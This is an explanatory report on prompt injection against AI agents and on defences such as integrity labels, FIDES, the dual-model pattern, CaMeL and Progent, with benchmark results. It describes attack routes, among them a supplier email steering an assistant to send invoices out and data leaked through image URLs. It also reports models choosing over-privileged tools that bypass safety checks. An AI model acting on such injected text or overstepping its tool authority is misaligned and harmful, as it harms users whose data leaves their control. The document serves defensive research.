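Fable 5.1 was more resistant than Opus 5 to the fixed attacks but much less resistant to Shade. Sonnet 5, from a cheaper line of models, did best against Shade by a wide margin. A low attack success rate on a fixed benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who has practised on the task. Anthropic describes the Shade test as deliberately permissive towards the attacker, since real attackers rarely know the exact setting they are attacking, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be detected.

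Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, though it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic released a later model, Fable 5.2, in November. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6, which has also been superseded, rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat, but attacks succeeded more often when they came through tools and outside content.

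### From one attempt to many

An attacker who can send one email can usually send more. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model resists 99% of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, and published results for Claude models show how much this matters. The Decoder reported Gray Swan's figures for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reported Anthropic's for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. The table compares the formula's predictions with these results and with those from Shade. Where tests separated results with and without probes or other added safeguards against injection, the table uses the results without them.

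| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted chance of at least one success | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 77.5% |
| Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 17.5% |

The formula always overestimates the attacker's chances because successes cluster. A model may often fail in one scenario and resist all 200 attempts in another. Opus 4.6 was an extreme case. VentureBeat reported that it resisted every attempt in a constrained coding environment, yet attacks on it in computer use reached a success rate of 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

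This is good news for a company whose agent happens to work in a resistant setting, but the company can't easily tell whether its agent does. An average rate per attempt, which most announcements lead with, doesn't show this either.

Clustering also gives little protection against an attacker with many targets. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes. At Fable 5.1's single-attempt attack success rate of 0.1%, an attack on a thousand comparable inboxes would succeed once on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

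### Choosing the narrowest tool

A model may also use more authority than it needs when nobody is attacking it. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built a benchmark, ToolPrivBench, to measure this. Each of its 544 scenarios has a task and six simulated tools, any of which could complete the task. Three are standard tools, and three have broader access, make larger changes or bypass safeguards.

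In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. The standard tools make the change through the normal personnel system, with its checks and notifications. One broader tool writes directly to the employee database, and another uses master credentials to update every company directory.

Yang and colleagues define an over-privileged choice formally. Let p(t) be the privilege level of tool *t*, and let Uᵢ be the set of sufficient tools that the agent has not yet ruled out at step *i*. Choosing a tool *h* is over-privileged if

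there is a tool *l* in Uᵢ with p(l) < p(h)

The benchmark treats a standard tool as ruled out once the agent has tried it. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, and a second call succeeds. The broader tools always work. An agent makes an over-privileged choice if it switches to a broader tool before trying all three standard ones.

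Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Failures made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Models also differed in the kind of excess privilege they chose. Qwen3-8B chose over-privileged tools in 87.1% of the scenarios where the broader tools bypassed safety checks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose over-privileged tools most often where those tools had effects that outlasted the task, at 16.5% and 6.6% respectively. Perhaps safety training taught these two models to notice a missing check more readily than access that nobody would later remove, but the benchmark can't establish the cause.

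Yang and colleagues found that an instruction to follow least privilege helped only a little once failures accumulated, and that further training helped much more. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried a cheaper remedy. They added a note to each tool's description with its privilege class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In October 2026 they ran all 544 scenarios on eight models, some of them in Yang and colleagues' study, under five conditions:

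- no added information
- an instruction to use the least privileged tool
- the privilege notes
- the instruction and the notes together
- notes of the same format giving each tool's typical response time

In the model where they helped most, the privilege notes halved the rate of over-privileged choices, a drop of 19.3 percentage points. The notes on response time did not have this effect, so models were responding to the information about privilege and not just to extra text. On most models, however, the privilege notes mainly delayed the switch to a higher-privilege tool until the agent had tried every standard tool once. The benchmark doesn't count such a late switch as over-privileged, even though retrying a standard tool would have worked.

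Parkinson and colleagues therefore also measured the share of scenarios that an agent completed without using any broader tool. Combining the instruction with the notes raised this share on seven of the eight models. In the best case it rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, so in almost half the scenarios the agent still used a broader tool or didn't finish the task.

Part of the difficulty may be that people don't fully agree on what least privilege means for a given tool. A language model drafted the privilege notes, and an independent rater assigned the same privilege class to 82% of a sample. Most disagreements were over whether a tool that writes data should also count as an administrative tool. In real use, someone trustworthy would have to supply the notes, because a tool's publisher could describe a powerful tool as harmless.

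None of these experiments included an attacker, but the results suggest that someone who could make a narrow tool fail might push an agent toward a broader one without giving it any instructions. The experiments also used older models, and newer ones may choose better.

The principle of least privilege limits the authority a program holds as well as the authority it uses, so even a model that always chose correctly would satisfy only part of it. An agent that always picks the personnel system still holds the master credentials. If an attacker later gets it to misbehave, the damage depends on the authority it holds, even if it rarely used that authority before.

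### Why a low failure rate may not be enough

Many accepted security boundaries are probabilistic. Someone could in principle guess a password or one of Close's web-keys, although a randomly chosen 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values and a clever attacker is no more likely to guess it than anyone else. Critics of model-based defences, including the NCSC, hold that a system which only probably follows the rules cannot be a security boundary. Stated that simply, their claim would also rule out passwords and web-keys.

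The better argument is that a model's failure rate sets no such minimum on the effort an attacker needs. The rate describes one set of attacks, and an attacker who works harder or thinks differently can raise it, as Gray Swan's successive tests showed. Nasr and colleagues make the same distinction, accepting defences that would take more computing power to break than current technology can deliver, but not those that a cluster of processors can break in a day. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, so an attack developed against one copy can work against every customer's agent. A developer who finds a successful attack has no faulty line of code to correct, and further training may stop that attack but not similar ones.

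People rely on operating systems despite their bugs, but a bug is a departure from a rule that the programmers can state and restore. It seems that a model shouldn't be the only defence between a stranger's text and a serious loss, though its resistance is still useful. Even the detectors that Nasr and colleagues defeated can stop unsophisticated attacks, and a model that refuses 99.9% of attempts leaves far fewer for other defences to handle.

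### Prompt injection as social engineering

OpenAI has moved some way toward this view. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which a fraudster manipulates a person into giving something away. Outside researchers reported one such attack on ChatGPT in 2025, an email that looked like ordinary correspondence about a company reorganisation. In testing, it worked half the time when the user had asked for thorough research on the day's emails.

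A filter has trouble catching such an email because it has to detect a lie, often without the facts that would expose it. OpenAI therefore compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer gives the worker rules and training but expects some customers to deceive them anyway, so separate software caps the refunds and flags suspicious messages. Such controls are meant to limit the harm a deceived agent can do, and Meta's support assistant lacked one.

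OpenAI looks for places where a way for an outsider to influence the agent (a source) can connect to an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances (a sink). In the office, the supplier's email is a source and the sending tool is a sink. For links, ChatGPT's Safe Url mechanism is designed to detect when the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information for confirmation or blocks the transmission and prompts the agent to find another way.

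A similar control in the mail tool would show the employee the invoices and the outside address before anything left the company. It would work even if the email had deceived the model, provided the employee read the request properly. OpenAI asks users to check carefully that an action looks right before they confirm it, which puts some of the burden on a person who may be approving dozens of requests a day.

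The comparison with a human worker is less reassuring when many agents run the same model. A fraudster whose story works on one support worker may find the next one warier, but thousands of agents running the same model are likely to react to the story in much the same way. Limits on each agent's refunds would then need to account for losses across all of them.

OpenAI still relies heavily on the model. It says most of the attacks it knows of fail because safety training leads the agent to refuse, and it expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person does. Its controls outside the model are for attacks the model fails to resist.

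### Vague requests

Another argument is that the model should have more responsibility, because it is the only component that can understand a request well enough to apply least privilege to it. No permission can settle whether a request to deal with the supplier's email covers old invoices, and a rule strict enough to stop every questionable reply would also stop many that the employee wanted. Tymshare's rules for opening files had the same problem, even though file access is simple compared with office correspondence.

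The experiments on tool choice support part of this. Parkinson and colleagues point out that access controls limit the actions available to an agent, but the agent still chooses among them, and a better choice does less damage when something goes wrong.

But an attacker can target the same judgement. Nasr and colleagues found that successful attacks often presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task. The vaguer the task, the more actions can pass as steps in it. A second model's review helps only if that model has better evidence than the first. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic combines its probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, and it argues that an attack would have to defeat both. Because the probes inspect the model's input and the classifier inspects its output, they are less likely to make the same mistake. But both are trained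 systems, and the permission reviewers in He and colleagues' tests usually approved harmful tasks once the harness had presented them as user messages.

The need for judgement justifies letting the model choose within limits, but not letting it set those limits. Ordinary software could restrict the assistant to addresses that the employee has already used for the supplier, while the model decides which invoices the request covers. A deceived model might then send the supplier more than it should, but it couldn't send the invoices to a stranger. If the supplier really had changed its address, the assistant would have to ask the employee.

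## Carrying a text's source along with it

A limit on addresses protects the invoices but doesn't record who asked for them. To counter promotion itself, a harness has to track each text's source as the text moves between messages. Security engineers do this with integrity labels, which record how far a system should trust a piece of data. The harness stores the label separately from the text, so nothing the supplier writes in an email can change the email's label.

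### Biba's low-water-mark rule

Kenneth Biba worked out rules for such labels in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a study for the US Air Force. Military systems already used secrecy labels to control who could read a file. Biba pointed out that some files need protection from tampering even if everyone may read them. A malicious change to a database of transport routes, for example, could wreck logistics in an emergency.

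Biba gave each program and each file an integrity level. Under his low-water-mark policy, a program that reads a file drops to the file's level if that is lower than its own:

new level of program = min(level of program, level of file)

From then on, the program can modify only files, and call only programs, at or below its new level. Biba proved that information therefore never moves from a file to one at a higher level, no matter how many programs pass it along.

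The rule works the same way for data. If a text *z* draws on two others, *x* and *y*, then

label(z) = min(label(x), label(y))

A document that mixes trusted and untrusted text is therefore untrusted.

If labels could only fall, a system would soon become useless, so there has to be a way to raise them. Endorsement means that someone with the authority to raise a label does so deliberately. Rajani and colleagues used the word for exempting a piece of code from their definition of an attack, but here it applies to data.

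### The supplier's email with a label

Two labels, trusted and untrusted, are enough for the office assistant:

1. The employee asks for a summary of the supplier's email and a reminder about the delivery date. The harness labels the request trusted.
2. The mail tool returns the email, and the harness labels it untrusted.
3. The assistant writes a summary. It draws on both the request and the email, so it is untrusted.
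4. The assistant hands the reminder to a subagent. The harness copies the employee's request into the subagent's context, where it is still trusted, and adds the summary as separate, untrusted material.
5. The subagent generates a call to the sending tool, with past invoices attached. It has read the summary, so the call is untrusted, and the harness blocks it or asks the employee.

If the assistant had written the subagent's task in its own words after reading the email, the task would also be untrusted, even if the harness delivered it as a user message. Promotion could still make the subagent more likely to attempt the call, as in He and colleagues' experiments, but the attempt would fail the harness's check.

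Labels also help with legitimate promotion. When the employee asks the assistant to follow the finance handbook, the harness could treat the request as an endorsement of the handbook and record that endorsement with Friday's task. A task the assistant had copied from the supplier's email would have no such record.

### Variables and restricted questions in FIDES

Microsoft researchers built these rules into an agent design called FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Each piece of data has an integrity label and a confidentiality label, and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data. Text that draws on two documents is open only to people who may read both. A metadata field can label a whole tool result or a single part of it, so the harness could treat an email's sender address as trusted if the mail server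 has authenticated it, and still treat the body as untrusted. Gros and Gleave complained that roles could not make this kind of distinction with one label.

Ordinary software checks the labels before each tool call. One policy allows a consequential action only if everything that led to it is trusted. Another allows data to leave only if every recipient is already allowed to read it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, let a sending tool run if the call meets either policy. After reading the email, the assistant could still send the supplier another copy of an invoice at the address that first received it, but sending it to a new address would fail both policies.

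With these checks alone, an assistant that had read one untrusted email could do little afterwards. FIDES therefore keeps such text away from the main model. When a tool returns something that would lower the context's label, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use the name in a later tool call, and the harness fills in the contents when it runs the call. This lets the assistant forward an email without reading it. If the task requires a summary, a second model with no tools reads the email and puts the summary in another variable. Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models this way in 2023, and Google DeepMind's CaMeL also does so.

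Sometimes the main model has to know something about the hidden text before it can decide what to do. Suppose the employee asks for a calendar entry if the supplier has proposed a meeting:

1. The harness stores the email in a variable.
2. The main model has the isolated model answer whether the email proposes a meeting, with yes and no as the only possible answers.
3. The main model reads the answer.
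4. If it is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and the participants into a second variable.
5. The main model passes that variable to the calendar tool.

The software that runs the isolated model restricts its output to the permitted answers during generation, so the model cannot return a sentence containing instructions. FIDES records the type of answer in the label, and a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted prose. In doing so, the policy endorses one bit. The supplier can still determine whether a calendar entry appears, but cannot turn the entry into an email with invoices attached.

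### Security and lost usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark, with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker tasks. They labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. For GPT-4o, the table gives the number of successful injections and the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
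|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks provide the security here, and the variables recover some of the lost work. An attacker could not get around the checks by rewording an email, because the software compares only labels. So these zeros are stronger evidence than a model's perfect score on a fixed set of attacks, provided the labels and policies are right.

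AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues dismissed them after inspection. They excluded, among other things, injections that altered some text without changing what the agent did or leaking anything. A supplier's email that caused the summary to omit the price increase would fall into that category, though the employee might still object to the omission.

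Many of the failures on banking tasks were intended. In these tasks, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file made the context untrusted, which blocked the payment. A coding agent that has to follow a README would have the same trouble. Other failures happened because the model handled variables poorly, and a better model helped. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. The tests left out restricted questions, so they don't measure how much those would help.

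Kolluri and colleagues think such comparisons understate the benefit of labels, because the ordinary agent in the table acts without asking anyone, whereas many real products ask the user to approve each consequential action. They therefore counted the approvals each agent needed across all the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With o3-mini, an agent that always asked needed 48.2 approvals on average. An agent that checked labels and asked only when a call broke a policy needed 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8.

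Prudentia is a version of FIDES that gives the model access to the labels and policies so it can take them into account when planning. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many user approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). When no approvals were available, Prudentia with o3-mini completed 59.1% of tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent that always asked for approval. The approval counts assume a user who approves every legitimate action and stops every malicious one.

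### When everything becomes untrusted

Biba admitted that his low-water-mark policy had "rather disagreeable behavior". A program could lock itself out of files it needed by reading the wrong one, and the only way to recover was to restart it. In a variant where files also took on the integrity level of whatever modified them, every program and file could end up at the lowest level.

Agents have the same problem. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature. In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), Microsoft acknowledges that one untrusted item in the context makes the rest of the run untrusted, unless the developer explicitly drops it.

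Variables slow the spread by keeping untrusted text out of the context, and labels on single fields keep one untrusted field from making the whole result untrusted. Restarting is also easier for an agent than it was for Biba's programs. A harness can start a fresh subagent that receives only the employee's request. If the subagent reads the supplier's email, its context becomes untrusted, but the main agent's context stays trusted as long as the subagent's report comes back in a variable.

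The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that variables preserve firm guarantees but add a lot of running time, and calls for principled rules on when a system may relax a label. Microsoft is considering whether labels could decay when the harness shortens a long conversation. Under Biba's rule, a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted, so relaxing its label just because it is shorter would mean trusting text that nobody had checked.

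Biba's strict integrity policy avoids the spread by forbidding a program from reading anything below its own level. GitHub has adopted something similar for agents that work on code repositories. In GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, merged code ranks highest, followed by content from project members, outside contributors, and accounts with no history, in that order. A developer sets a minimum level, and the agent never receives anything below it.

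The drawback, as Biba identified, is that much of the data becomes unreachable. An agent that reviews code can manage with merged code alone, but one like Cline's issue sorter has to read what strangers write. Excluding accounts with no history would make an attack like the one on Cline less convenient, but it would also block some genuine reports.

### Tracing what influenced an output

Applying Biba's rule requires knowing what a text draws on. Any token in a language model's context may affect any token of its output, and nobody can reliably work out which ones did. FIDES therefore cautiously gives each output the lowest label in the model's context. An assistant that has read the supplier's email would need approval to book a room for an unrelated meeting, even though the email probably had nothing to do with the booking.

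Other systems try to be more exact. Costa and colleagues describe a method that looks for a smaller set of messages that would produce a similar answer, then regenerates the answer from those messages alone. The model does not receive the omitted text, so that text cannot affect the wording of the new answer. RTBAS, another 2025 design, estimates influence from the model's attention patterns or from a second model's judgement. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two later systems: NeuroTaint, which follows untrusted data through both ordinary code and models, and Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted data has influenced sensitive values in a tool call.

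These refinements allow more work to proceed, but estimates of influence can be wrong, and an attacker could look for text that steers the model but that the estimator judges irrelevant. A system that relies on these estimates loses part of what distinguished label checks from a well-trained model.

Hidden text can also have effects that the labels don't track. Suppose an agent writes to a customer only if a confidential file contains that customer's name. Even if the message includes nothing from the file, anyone who notices it learns something about the file. FIDES's confidentiality guarantee does not cover such leaks, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that they can be efficient in systems where data and control are interchangeable. Costa and colleagues accept these leaks because preventing them would essentially bar the agent from public actions once it had read anything secret.

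A trusted label does not guarantee that a text is correct, either. A program can't leak a secret it hasn't read, but it can introduce bad information without reading any, as *Integrity*, a Purdue University lecture on Biba's model, points out. If the assistant misremembers a colleague's address while working only from the employee's request, the wrong address is still labelled trusted. Kolluri and colleagues concede that labels can replace human approval as a defence against attackers, but not against the model's own mistakes.

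### Deciding what to endorse

Someone has to decide when a text's trust label may be raised. Prudentia lets the model ask the user to endorse a text before the model reads it. If a harmless but untrusted email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each task separately.

An employee in the office who endorses the supplier's email so that the assistant can act on the delivery dates also endorses the line about invoices, which the assistant could then act on too. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users release confidential data in the same wholesale way, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. That reasoning seems to apply to endorsement as well. Endorsing only the delivery dates, or a yes-or-no answer, would be safer.

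GitHub lets a project's maintainers endorse issues and comments during reviews they already do. They can add an approval label or, if the developer allows it, a thumbs-up. A thumbs-down from a maintainer overrides both. An intruder who takes over a maintainer's account can write comments that the system treats as approved. GitHub relies on other controls, such as a network firewall, to limit the damage.

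Software could also endorse documents. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might raise a document's label after a prompt injection detector has cleared it, but they caution against diluting the guarantees. Nasr and colleagues' attacks defeated such detectors, so a detector that could raise labels would become the easiest part of the system to attack.

The original label matters as much as any later change to it. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a tool that the developer forgot to label counts as trusted and public. Its output would remain trusted through every later step. Cline's template had the same fault, because it put the text in the wrong place from the start. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead.

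### Provenance fields in message formats

A message format that kept provenance separate from role would need labels that stay with text when it moves to another message. Labels would have to apply to parts of a message, since a template can paste a stranger's words among the developer's. Tool calls would need labels as well as tool results, so that a tool could label its output based on its inputs. Only the harness and sources it trusts should be able to set labels, and the provenance record should include any endorsement and who gave it.

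The roles and block types in OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's formats identify only the channel through which a text last arrived. If an agent passes an email's text to a subagent as its task, the text's new role or block type no longer shows that it came from an email.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had annotations since March 2025, but they describe tools, not the content that tools return. The `openWorldHint` annotation indicates that a tool deals with outside parties, so a cautious harness could treat that tool's output as untrusted. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, all of these annotations are hints, and a harness must distrust them unless they come from a trusted server, because a server could claim that a tool only reads files and then delete them.

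SEP-1913, a draft proposal from engineers at GitHub and OpenAI, would add labels to tool results. A version of a post on a Model Context Protocol (2026) development site describes how the labels would spread. Sensitivity could only rise during a session, and the list of sources would grow as data moved between contexts. In April 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* still listed as an open question whether tool results should have annotations.

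Microsoft and GitHub have put labels in `_meta`, a general-purpose field that MCP already provides. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which a tool call as a whole is labeled untrusted and public, while the message it would send is labeled trusted and open to two named readers. GitHub's MCP server can return labels for files and issues. An experimental setting in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, combines these into a label for the whole context and checks that label before some tool calls.

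GitHub's server uses coarse labels, with only two integrity values, trusted and untrusted, and leaves enforcement to a separate service (pkg.go.dev, 2026). It labels everything from a private repository trusted, including any outsider's text that an employee has pasted there. Microsoft plans to propose a fuller version to the MCP community. Because `_meta` is optional, a harness that doesn't recognise the labels can ignore them and run the call.

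## Limiting tool authority with capabilities

Labels help a harness decide whether to run a call, but the office assistant still holds a credential for the employee's whole mailbox. Several designs restrict what the model can do once a stranger's text has misled it, on the assumption that this will eventually happen.

### A privileged model and a quarantined model

Willison (2023), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed an early design of this kind in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The design divides the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them.

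As in FIDES, the controller stores outside text in variables and shows the privileged model only the variables' names. The supplier's line about invoices therefore reaches only a model that cannot send anything.

As the one exception, Willison allowed the quarantined model to pass back a choice from a fixed set of categories, similar to the restricted questions in FIDES. He also describes a related pattern in which a separate subagent reads each file and returns only whether the file is relevant.

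He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It is also not a capability system in Hardy's sense, because a variable's name refers to an email without granting any right to act, and the privileged model can still run any tool by naming it.

### The lethal trifecta

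Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave a simpler test for people who use agents but don't build them, which is most users. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The office assistant has all three: private data in the mailbox, untrusted content in the supplier's email and external communication through the sending tool. Removing any one would keep the invoices inside the company.

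An assistant can leak data even without a tool for sending messages. If it displays an image from an attacker's website, the request for the image can carry stolen text in its web address. Users can also unknowingly combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, because MCP encourages them to mix tools from different sources. GitHub's MCP server provided all three by itself, since it could read private code, read public issues written by strangers and publish proposed changes. Vendors have usually fixed such attacks by blocking the route through which data leaves, but they can't do that when customers combine the tools themselves.

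The test covers theft but not other damage. For example, an agent can delete the employee's mail at a stranger's request even if it has no way to communicate externally.

### CaMeL

Willison missed a flaw in his two-model design. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model chooses the right steps without reading the notes, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from them. Anyone who can edit the notes can put in their own address and receive the document.

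Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere pointed this out in 2025 and proposed CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", as a remedy. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, described it as the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. It works as follows:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a plan, written in a restricted form of Python, before any tool runs.
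2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, executes the plan and calls the tools.
3. Where the plan needs something from outside text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which returns a value of a specified type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

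Writing the plan first protects the control flow (which tools run and in what order), and the tags protect the data flow (the values those tools receive).

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the supplier whichever invoice its latest email requests, at the address it gives. The plan might look like this:

```
email = get_latest_email("supplier")
number = ask_quarantined("Which invoice?", email)
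address = ask_quarantined("Which address?", email)
invoice = get_invoice(number)
send_email(to=address, attachment=invoice)
```

The company's policy might allow `send_email` only if the address comes from a trusted source and the recipient is allowed to read the attachment. The address in this plan came from the supplier's email, so the check fails and the assistant has to ask the employee. If the plan had taken the address from the company's own supplier list, the call would pass that part of the check.

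The supplier also chose the invoice number and could have given a competitor's. The tag on that invoice wouldn't list the supplier as a reader, so the policy would deny the call. This is close to Hardy's original case, with an invoice number in place of a file name. If the employee had asked only for a summary, the plan would have contained no call to `send_email`, and nothing in the email could have added one.

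The tags that CaMeL calls capabilities are not capabilities in Hardy's sense. An email address is text that anyone can write, and holding it gives no right to send mail there. The list of readers is an access-control list attached to a value. CaMeL improves on Tymshare's operating system because its interpreter tracks where each name came from. This makes CaMeL closer to FIDES than to Hardy's repaired compiler.

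### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

In *Kairos* (2026), an undefended agent completed 82.7% of ordinary tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark, and 47.0% of attacks on the agent succeeded. The next table shows the percentage of user tasks completed in the original CaMeL results, which *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces.

| Model | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
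|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 of 963 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 of 963 |

Attacks almost never worked, but the number of tasks completed depended heavily on the model. Later tests found a larger drop in task completion. CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks in *Kairos*. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version completed 29 of 97 tasks, though none of 629 attacks succeeded.

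*The LLMbda Calculus* reports separate tests of the plan and the policy checks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file read that a plan for the user's task would never contain. With the policy checks off, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded. With the checks on, none succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.7% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2 and from 70.8% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5.

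On this benchmark, writing the plan first provided most of the security, and the checks accounted for much of the lost work. These figures may understate how much the checks help, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and an attacker who knew the design would concentrate on the values in the plan, such as Bob's address.

### Repairs and extensions to CaMeL

*The LLMbda Calculus* also identifies gaps in CaMeL's tags. For example, a plan might set a variable to true and change it to false only when a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so the interpreter leaves the variable marked as public even though its value reveals that the balance isn't low. In another case, inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text made the value trusted, which is the mistake in Cline's template on a smaller scale. These gaps mean that CaMeL's tags are not a guarantee,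 although a supplier's email can't produce such a plan by itself.

The paper's own agent, RANDORI, runs on an interpreter whose security properties its designers proved in the proof-checking language Lean. RANDORI's model tries out its plan on artificial data before running it on real accounts. It can also endorse specific untrusted values in advance, for instance when the user has asked it to pay a bill described in a file. With GPT-5.2, RANDORI completed 75% of the ordinary banking tasks. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Without endorsement, the completion rate with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%.

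*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness: CaMeL checks each call only when the plan reaches it, so an agent may do hours of work before a forbidden last step is blocked. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a model of every path it could take and checks those paths before any tool runs. If a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer, CaMeLoT can find a path that disconnects one without approval and return it to the privileged model, which repairs the plan. It can also enforce rules about a whole run, such as that the agent must eventually close any ticket it opens. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects safe plans, and it can't check conditions that depend on actual values until the plan runs.

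### Tool rules for each task

Other designs let a single model read everything but restrict its tool calls. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every call against rules about tools and their arguments. If the employee asks for a summary, a model reads the request and drafts a policy that allows the assistant to read the supplier's latest email. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so an attempt to send invoices fails.

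Agents often discover partway through a task that they need another tool, so the drafting model can propose a new policy after a tool returns its result. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change needs approval unless the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not. A solver, a program that decides logical statements, compares the two policies, so an attacker who fools the drafting model cannot disguise a wider policy as a narrower one.

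With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent remained about as useful. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approved all of them, so the solver could not have stopped a harmful expansion of the policy in that test. The 1.0% attack success rate therefore depended partly on the drafting model not proposing one. In *SecureClaw*'s comparison, an adapted version of Progent let through at least 20 of 629 attacks but completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL.

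*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that text in a tool result could lead Progent's update step to loosen the rules. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) describes Conseca, which avoids this by letting the model that drafts the policy read only trusted material. Instructions in the supplier's email then can't influence the policy, but the policy also can't take account of any other information in the email.

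A Progent policy is an access list, but a much more fine-grained one than usual because it applies to a single task and covers the arguments of each call. The model still gives the recipient's name as text, and software checks whether that name is allowed.

### Credentials for one task

Progent's rules protect the mailbox only if every request is checked against them. If an attacker gets an agent to run commands and read its stored credentials, the rules no longer help. Developers can limit the damage by giving the agent a credential with fewer permissions.

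Applications commonly get access to a user's account on another service through OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens with a stated scope. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as `files.read` doesn't specify the task, which documents it concerns, who may receive them or how often the agent may use the token. It also doesn't expire when the task ends. They describe delegation without such limits as ambient authority that an agent can reuse across tasks.

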